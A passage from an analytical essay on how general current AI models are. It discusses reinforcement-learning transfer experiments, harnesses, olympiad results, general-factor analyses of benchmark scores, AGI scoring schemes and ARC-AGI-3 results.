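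The two copies did about equally well on the 2024 AIME, rising from 13.0% to 55.7% with reinforcement learning and to 52.0% with imitation, but they differed greatly on other tests. The reinforcement-learning copy improved from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions, and it followed exact instructions about as well as before. The imitating copy also improved at science, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

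Cheng and colleagues drew on the same collection of mathematics problems but trained two different models by reinforcement learning, Qwen and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
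| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, but had the opposite effects on Gemma. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, so it had less to apply to other tasks.

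Some of these changes may have little to do with reasoning. Huan and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen at 10.7% on ACPBench, but Cheng and colleagues measured it at 54.3%. The weights were the same, so the gap must come from how each team ran or scored the test. A model could gain a lot on such a test just by learning to state its answer in the expected form. Qwen's jump on CoQA looks suspicious for the same reason. The gains in programming and science are more convincing, because the two teams got almost identical scores for the untrained model.

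*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging results. It compares 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming, and knowledge of fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the areas they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their own areas. However, eight also got worse inside them, so some of these models were poor examples of what reinforcement learning can do.

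Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose 3.13 points on mathematics but fell 1.81 points overall on everything else, where it improved at programming and did worse on knowledge tests. This is better evidence than the survey, though the model was small and had already learned from the solutions of a much stronger reasoning model. It may therefore have picked up most of the transferable habits before the experiment began.

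Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model tends to use, and that this helps on other tasks where the same strategies work. Their explanation fits both the gains and the losses. One programming problem asked for every place where one pattern occurs close to another. Before training, Qwen compared the occurrences pair by pair in all 16 attempts. After training on mathematics alone, it used binary search, a much faster method that repeatedly halves a sorted list, in 11 of 16. A tendency like this wouldn't help with a question about contract law, and it could hurt performance if it displaced a better approach.

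Training on other tasks can also improve a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took a model with 7 billion weights and used only logic puzzles in the later stages of its training. They then tested it on very hard olympiad-style problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The score rose from 16% to 23% after the model learned to imitate another model's puzzle solutions, and to 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached 36% when they instead used a version of reinforcement learning that also rewarded unusual correct solutions. The model had already seen plenty of mathematics in its first stage of training, so the puzzles probably taught it to search and check its work rather than any new mathematics.

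The experiments show transfer between tasks that can be solved with the same methods, but little reliable transfer to tasks that depend on different knowledge. Developers don't have to rely on transfer, because they can collect checkable problems in programming, science and office work and apply the same training procedure to each. This stage resembles Ngo's task-based approach, applied to a model that is already broad. It favours work that a program can mark, which is one reason a model may be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at something that looks easier.

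### Tools and harnesses

A harness gives a model tools and can also send a failed attempt back for revision. Tools widen the range of jobs the model can do. If it can operate a spreadsheet, for example, it can finish jobs that it couldn't finish with text alone. The loop of attempting, checking and revising mostly improves how well the model does a job.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) measures how much a model's harness affects its score on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which the organisers released after the models' training data ended. The researchers ran each model in its provider's coding harness and in their own, AutoFyn. Switching to AutoFyn raised the open model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32.0 points out of 42 with no change to its weights, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0. In both harnesses, only the strongest model solved Problem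 3, so AutoFyn did not make up for everything the weaker models lacked.

One harness can also work across several subjects. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow of solving, reviewing and verifying, with GPT-5.6 as its main model. It reached the gold-medal threshold in the 2026 olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry and informatics. The same workflow raised GPT-5.6's score on Lean-Eval, a test of proofs in the formal language Lean, from 112 to 251 out of 304. A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, which gives the workflow a reliable way to find mistakes that it would not have for a business plan.

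### From silver to full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO gives the best comparison between specialised and general systems, because the problems are new each year and both kinds have attempted them.

In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. AlphaProof, trained by a method related to AlphaZero's, searched for proofs in Lean. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together, the systems solved four of the six problems and earned a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. They took two to three days, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Neither system could do more general tasks, such as explaining its proof to a student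 or writing an email.

A year later, general-purpose models overtook them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes how an experimental OpenAI model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. The IMO certified Google's result, whereas OpenAI had former medallists grade its proofs.

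"General-purpose" needs some qualification here, because Google had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and general hints about IMO problems. Publicly available models did much worse, scoring below 40% on the same exam in *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on competitions as soon as they take place. Even the gold-level models failed to find the right final answer to the sixth problem, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes as needing creativity and abstraction.

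In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu received full marks, 42 points, under the International Mathematical Olympiad's official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. An American investor said that four more models had scored 42 in his own tests, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents marked those answers.

Another official entrant is hard to classify as either general or specialised. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, combined NVIDIA's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra with two copies that they had trained further on proofs. All three wrote proofs, and the two specialists judged them during the search. The system used no formal language or outside tools and scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. In their tests, adding a second version of the model solved problems that the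 first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts helped little. The system overestimated its score at about 32, because it gave credit for proofs of problems 3 and 6 that earned only one point each from the official graders.

The 2024 systems could not have developed into general-purpose models, as we would expect from the first-step argument. But some of their methods carried over. The later models also learned by reinforcement from answers that could be checked, and harnesses like NVIDIA's also search through many candidate proofs. The general models added the ability to read the question and reason in ordinary language, which came from broad training.

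### Where specialised systems still lead

Broad training has not produced the best system in every field. Stockfish remains far stronger at chess than any language model that plays without an engine. It can examine tens of millions of positions a second, while a model reasoning in words can write out only a few lines of play in that time.

AlphaFold keeps its lead in predicting protein structure for a different reason. Very little of the information it uses appears in ordinary text, and a network designed around geometry handles that information more efficiently. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory. It compares a protein with related ones from other species to find parts that tend to change together, since these are often close together in the folded molecule, and then produces coordinates for the atoms.

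These cases support Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that specialised systems will outperform general ones, at least where a task needs enormous amounts of fast calculation or unusual kinds of data. They matter less for what a general system can accomplish, because a general-purpose model can run Stockfish or AlphaFold as a tool, much as a biologist uses AlphaFold. The breadth then belongs to the whole system, including its harness, and there is little reason to leave out the tools when assessing what AI can do in the world.

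### Whether the models only cover a great deal

The strongest objection to calling these models general is that their training data contains an example of nearly everything people ask for. Goertzel calls them "closed-scope" AI. He thinks they are still narrow, because their scope is limited to the tasks exemplified on the Internet, but that this scope is so much broader than any one person's that users don't notice its limits.

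A model that relies on coverage should do well on a problem that resembles one in its training data and badly on an equally hard problem that doesn't. If the model generalises, its score should depend mostly on how hard the problem is. The best way to tell which it is doing would be to use tasks that people wrote after its training ended and that also need an unfamiliar method. The date alone isn't enough, because a new problem can restate an old one. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős Problem #397 seemed to settle a question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Liu notes that the problem had already appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012.

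The crudest form of the objection, that models look up stored answers, has been implausible since GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions they had tested and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating. The new olympiad problems of 2025 and 2026 rule out stored answers more firmly, though olympiad problems follow a recognisable style and models have trained on thousands of older ones.

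Research mathematics is a harder test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten results from their current research. Liu reports that an internal OpenAI model proved about five of them and that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had six proofs accepted by a majority of assessors. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in June, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the best model on First Proof had again scored 6 out of 10, below the standard of top mathematicians. These scores suggest that the models can do more than reproduce known proofs but do not generalise as well as the people who wrote the problems.

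More striking results followed in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, and Liu writes that many mathematicians consider the proof worthy of a top journal because its method was so new. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and other researchers verified it by computer within a day. If nobody had found these answers before, the models could not have copied them from their training data.

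It is harder to be sure that nobody had already found the ideas. OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August, and researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. Developers also choose which successes to announce, and a success may be one of many attempts. Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study that covered 700.

These results refute the claim that models only repeat what they have read, but not Goertzel's broader claim that models can't generalise to contexts "qualitatively very different" from their training. Mathematics has an enormous written record, and developers have used more reinforcement learning on it than on almost any other subject. Connecting number theory to a problem in geometry is original, but both fields were in the training data. A better test would use settings with no written record, which the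 ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to provide. Another would leave a whole subject out of the first stage of training. Maniparambil and colleagues left mathematics out of only the later stages, because removing it completely would mean training a new model from scratch.

Goertzel's comparison with people is also uneven. He points out that a hundred years ago nobody knew how to do many of the tasks on today's Internet. But millions of people took a century to invent those tasks, and most individuals spend their working lives using methods that someone else taught them. Compared with one person, a model that finds a new proof by combining known ideas is already doing something unusual.

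Developers can also widen the scope of these models by adding text, examples and checkable problems to the training material whenever they find a gap. This could produce a system that handles nearly all recorded kinds of work, even if Goertzel is right about how it does so. Adding training material would help much less with work that leaves no record, such as learning which of a firm's written rules its staff follow.

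## Whether one general ability explains models' test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to all of them. Psychologists have since found the same positive correlations across many populations and sets of tests. One statistical dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

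Researchers still dispute the cause. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. Others think abilities help one another develop as a child grows. In both accounts, the correlations are real but no single ability produces them. Krakauer therefore separates "psychometric g", a pattern in a table of scores, from "psychological g", which would be something in the mind that causes the pattern.

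Language models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's. Krakauer's distinction applies to models too, so this correlation isn't necessarily evidence for the property claim (that generality is something other than skill at many tasks).

### Calculating the first principal component

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test marked in percentages counts the same as one marked in points. Then they choose a weight for each test so that the weighted total of the scores varies as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. This weighted total is the first principal component. Its variance, λ₁, is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation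 matrix of the tests. Each of the K tests contributes a variance of 1, so the first component's share of the total variance is λ₁/K.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, all the weights are equal and the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.79, a single factor explains (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or about 81%, of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, that share would be 8%. A share of 50%, in the middle of the human range, would need correlations of about 0.45. With only four tests, the same correlations would give 59%, so a small set of tests can make a general factor look stronger than it is.

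Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that part of each score reflects something the tests have in common and the rest is specific to that test. Its factors are meant to explain only the common part, so a factor's share of the common variation is not comparable with a component's share of all the variation. Researchers often decide how many factors to keep with parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than one that a table of random numbers of the same size would usually produce.

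### One dominant dimension

The most careful recent study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model through the same tests. Zhu wrote down his hypotheses and thresholds about an hour before he saved the firm's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, and 96 had scores on all twelve of his tests.

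Four of the tests were meant to resemble paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers jobs done by typing commands to a computer, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking require a model to use software tools to serve a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, physics, programming, long documents and following instructions.

Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, close to the 81% that the formula gives. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, because random tables of the same size can produce a second eigenvalue of up to about 1.57.

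Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, similarly found a single factor across 156 models and ten tests. It accounted for 75% of the variation and was closely related to every test. They took their scores from the same leaderboard, though, so this is only partly independent confirmation. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models on twelve tests in 2024, and Zhu reports that they found an average correlation of 0.73.

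Some studies find more than one factor. Zhu cites one that found three among 29 models and another that found eight among 60, and he points out that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data. Results differ much less on the size of the first factor than on how many smaller ones to count.

### How much release date and model size explain

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which would make their scores correlate even if the abilities were unrelated. To see how much this mattered, Zhu estimated how scores on each test rose with release date, subtracted that trend, and analysed what was left. He measured the change with a three-factor analysis, because in a one-factor analysis the single factor would account for 100% of the common variation by definition.

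The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 14.9-point drop was just short of his threshold of 15, and he reported that the hypothesis had failed. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. But parallel analysis still kept one factor after he removed the trend.

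Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models and five tests. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Shared improvement over time therefore seems to explain part of the general factor but not most of it.

Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Adjusting for the number of weights in each model lowered the average correlation between task scores from 0.64 to 0.48. In a conventional factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and a second accounted for 16%. Kearns argues that the larger factor is a stand-in for size. When he included size in his own statistical model, the larger factor split into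 two, which accounted for 41% and 36%. A third factor, which accounted for 14%, resembled the second factor from the conventional analysis.

This split is weaker evidence than it looks. Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%. When he only rescaled the scores, using no information about size, he got almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore seems to come from the rescaling rather than the adjustment for size. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share to 91.8%.

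Models could have a general ability even if size explained the whole factor. Larger models might do better on many tests because size gives them such an ability, and adjusting for size would then remove what Kearns was looking for. Adjusting for release date could remove it too, and Zhu acknowledges that the trend he subtracts contains real progress.

### Whether several factors predict better than one

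If a single ability explained everything the tests have in common, further factors would not help predict a new score. Zhu tested this by hiding one test at a time and predicting its results from the other eleven. He fitted each prediction on four-fifths of the configurations and checked it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until he had checked every configuration.

He summarised the eleven visible tests in two ways, as a plain average and as three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights, the average explained 77% of the variation in the four work-like tests and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). A second linear method gave nearly the same gain. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other tests, so the extra information was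 not specific to paid work.

The result reversed when Zhu used random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into smaller groups. With these methods, the three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better overall. That seems reasonable, since splitting only 96 configurations leaves few in each group. But his plan hadn't said which methods would get more weight, so he made that choice after the fact.

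He also left the other work-like tests among the eleven when he hid one, so the experiment can't show how well academic tests alone would predict performance at work.

The three factors roughly corresponded to completing tasks with tools, academic knowledge, and hard physics problems. All four work-like tests were most closely related to the tool-using factor, but so was a test of broad factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers. Two of the three pairs of factors were also correlated, at 0.67 and 0.72. The scores seem to reflect one large dimension and a few smaller ones, which improve predictions slightly but don't yet have reliable names.

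### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. He collected published scores for 39 models and divided them into four periods. For each period he analysed the models that had scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
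|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating models that reason well from those that recall a lot.

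Four models are far too few to show this. In a table of random numbers for four models and four tests, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance, because so few rows can't vary in many independent ways. The 64% is therefore about what unrelated scores would produce. Krakauer himself treats it as a description that needs more data, and the table is too small for parallel analysis.

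He has better evidence for a decline between the two middle periods. On five tests, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. He attributes the fall to real differences in how developers built their models, because he thinks the models within each period were released too close together for their dates to matter. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so the earlier models had more time to improve together.

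A narrower range of ability can also lower correlations by itself. Suppose every test score is the sum of one general ability and a random error with a variance of 1. If the ability has a variance of 9 across a group of models, any two tests correlate at 9/10, and the first principal component of four tests explains 92.5% of the variance in scores. In a group of more evenly matched models, where the ability has a variance of only 1, the correlation falls to 1/2 and the first component's share to 62.5%, even though the tests depend on the general ability just as much as before. Score ceilings have a similar effect, because a test stops separating the best models once they all score above 90%.

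Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores of 19 models and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Subtracting a component that weights five tests almost equally leaves each model with remainders that sum to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −1/4 whatever the models' abilities. The average therefore doesn't support his interpretation that gains in one ability come with losses in another. The individual correlations are more informative, and they show that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, as did school arithmetic with programming.

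Zhu's figures from July 2026 don't suggest that the general factor has kept shrinking. Scores on his tests had an average correlation of 0.79 nearly two years after reasoning models arrived. His configurations probably cover a wider range of ability than Krakauer's last group, which would raise the correlations, but his sample is 24 times as large.

### Epoch's single scale

The research organisation Epoch AI assumes one dimension from the start and uses it to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula for the score of model m on test b is

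score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps every score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Both models would score near 100% on a much easier test and near zero on a much harder one. A single test can therefore measure progress for only a few years, so Epoch combines many tests.

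A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as other models' scores connect their tests.

For tests with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. That is a good fit for one number per model, but it is an easier check than Zhu's because it uses the same scores that set the scale. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

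Greg Burnham of Epoch found the same profile when he ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data. His first component was close to Epoch's capability score. The second, which he called "Claudiness", picked out models that were good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model and that they chose it for simplicity.

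### What a general factor cannot show

Finding a general factor in models' test scores doesn't show what caused it. Developers could produce one by improving twelve unrelated skills by 20 points a year each. If models were released evenly over three years, and each score also varied at random with a standard deviation of 8 points, every pair of tests would correlate at about 0.82. The first component would account for 84% of the variance, a higher share than Zhu found, even though the models had no general ability.

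Zhu and Krakauer's adjustments show that release date doesn't fully explain why real models' scores on different tests correlate, but other common causes could also produce the correlation. Most language models learn from much the same Internet text. Developers also know which tests their customers look at, and a company with a large budget can buy better training material for mathematics, programming and office work at once. Its model will then lead on all three, even if training on one doesn't improve performance on the others.

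The reinforcement learning experiments are better evidence about cause, because researchers changed the training and observed the effects. Their mixed results suggest that finished models' scores correlate so highly in large part because developers improve many skills together. The results don't rule out a general ability that forms earlier, when a model learns from broad text.

Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac also preferred to speak of models' "achievement" rather than their intelligence, because the scores mostly reflected acquired knowledge and gave little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet objects to test scores for a similar reason.

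Haznitrama and colleagues looked for abilities that the usual tests might miss. One of their tasks was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. This is among the tests most closely related to g in people, but models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on eleven standard tests. The study included only ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the general factor extends to every task that people would call a test of intelligence.

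A general factor also doesn't show how close models are to human level. If three models scored 1%, 2% and 3% on every test, the first component would account for all the variation, even though all three models would get almost every question wrong. Epoch's scale has no human reference point either. Adding the same amount to every model's capability and every test's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the zero by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0. To learn how models compare with people, researchers have to give both the same tasks.

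Finally, the method can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so researchers can't correlate them with other scores and have to leave the test out. A set of models could therefore have a very strong general factor even if none of them could learn a new job over several months.

### What a forecaster can learn from correlated scores

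A forecaster can use the correlations without knowing their cause. When two tests correlate at 0.79, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on one should score about 0.79 standard deviations above average on the other. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 1 without any knowledge of the model. Predictions based on the average of many tests are more accurate. When Zhu predicted scores on the work-like tests from the average of the other tests, the typical error was 0.47.

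The fact that newer models are better explains only part of this pattern. In Zhu's analysis, release date and information about model size together explained 46% of the variation in the work-like tests, compared with 77% for the average of the other scores. A model that is unusually strong for its date on the tests it has been given will probably also be strong on similar tests that haven't been run yet.

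Ho and colleagues found that this extends to a rather different measurement. They compared their capability scores with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 individual tests with enough data, the median was 62%.

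This kind of inference was never possible with narrow systems. Deep Blue's chess rating didn't indicate how well any program could translate Russian, and if Stockfish were added to Zhu's table, its row would be blank. With general-purpose models, a rise in the overall score is a reason to check for untested abilities, including dangerous ones, and to reconsider when they might arrive.

The inference is less reliable the less the new case resembles the models in the table. It works less well for choosing between models released at about the same time, since their overall scores are closer together and their specialities matter more. Zhu's predictions for GDPval explained 88% of the variation but still clearly overestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The inference could also fail if developers changed how they train models. For example, a company that trained a model intensively on breaking into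 computers, and on little else, could greatly improve that skill while barely changing the model's average score.

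## How current models compare with human intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with human ability by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people and working out which parts the models could pass.

### Scores in ten cognitive domains

They divide the points in each of the ten domains among smaller skills. General knowledge has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Long-term memory storage covers skills such as recalling the gist of a story and continuing to follow a user's corrections without a reminder.

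| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the 30-point gain, 10 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve. Both models scored zero for storage because they kept nothing they had learned once a conversation ended.

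The total depends on how the domain scores are combined. If a system scores 60% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, its arithmetic mean, the kind Hendrycks and colleagues use, is (9 × 60 + 0)/10 = 54%, because strength in some domains makes up for weakness in another. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0, because a zero in any domain makes the whole product zero.

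The geometric mean is clearly too harsh, since it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, which would mean that AI made no progress between 2023 and 2025. It is also unstable near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 39%, while its arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57% to 57.1%. But the arithmetic mean is too lenient for many purposes. An otherwise normal employee who forgot everything overnight would score 90%, but would be less than 90% as useful as a normal one. The ten separate scores are more informative than either average.

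The choice of average changes how close a model seems to AGI, but not what counts as AGI, because both averages reach 100% only when every domain does. The choice matters most for extrapolation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart, and a straight line through their total scores would reach 100% in early 2029. However, both models scored zero on memory storage, so a straight line through those scores would never reach 100%.

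The scores also have a ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved new theorems would score no higher in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current systems as narrower than educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks. The total score reflects this narrowness but not how far the systems exceed people on those tasks.

### Google DeepMind's plan for comparing models with people

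A score of 57% is a share of the available points, so it doesn't show how many people would score higher. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They plan to give models and people the same tasks.

Researchers would first test a system on tasks for each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The tasks would be secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and an outside party would check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions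 and tools. Finally, the researchers would calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems and give no results for real ones. They don't think existing tests are good enough. They see large gaps in the testing of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the answers.

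One of their imagined systems beats the human median in all ten faculties, which they describe as matching at least half of the sample. This standard is stricter than it sounds. If people's scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would beat the median in all ten. A system could therefore miss the standard and still have a better all-round profile than most adults.

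### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

People and models have played the same games in ARC-AGI-3, a test that Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Without instructions, an AI agent has to explore each game, work out how it behaves and what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to harder levels (ARC Prize, 2026). One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, where the player has to discover the rules for getting past them by trial and error.

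There are 135 games, and people with no preparation have solved all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out the scoring. Each level earns

score = min(1, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. If h is 10, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The squared term penalises models that try everything until something works.

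The slogan "Humans score 100%" means that people solved every game, not that an ordinary player would score 100%. Someone who took one and a half times as many actions as the second-best player on a level would score 44% on that level.

A model's score is ambiguous too. A model could get 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by finishing 63% of the levels (weighted for difficulty) as efficiently as the baseline and failing the rest. The second pattern seems closer to what happens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules, although the organisers had expected them to solve games with many wasted moves.

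### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, with 0.37%. After ARC Prize revised its paper in April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives later scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. Two weeks after Sol, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in another that used OpenAI's own features.

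ARC Prize's *Results* now lists several models above 97%, but these are not standard-harness scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both these scores and standard-harness scores for some of the models. His small news site is the only source here for the newest standard scores, though his other figures agree with ARC Prize's list.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's features |
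|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% itself, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The score may not be strictly comparable with the 7.8%, because OpenAI said its settings had tripled the score, whereas 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%.

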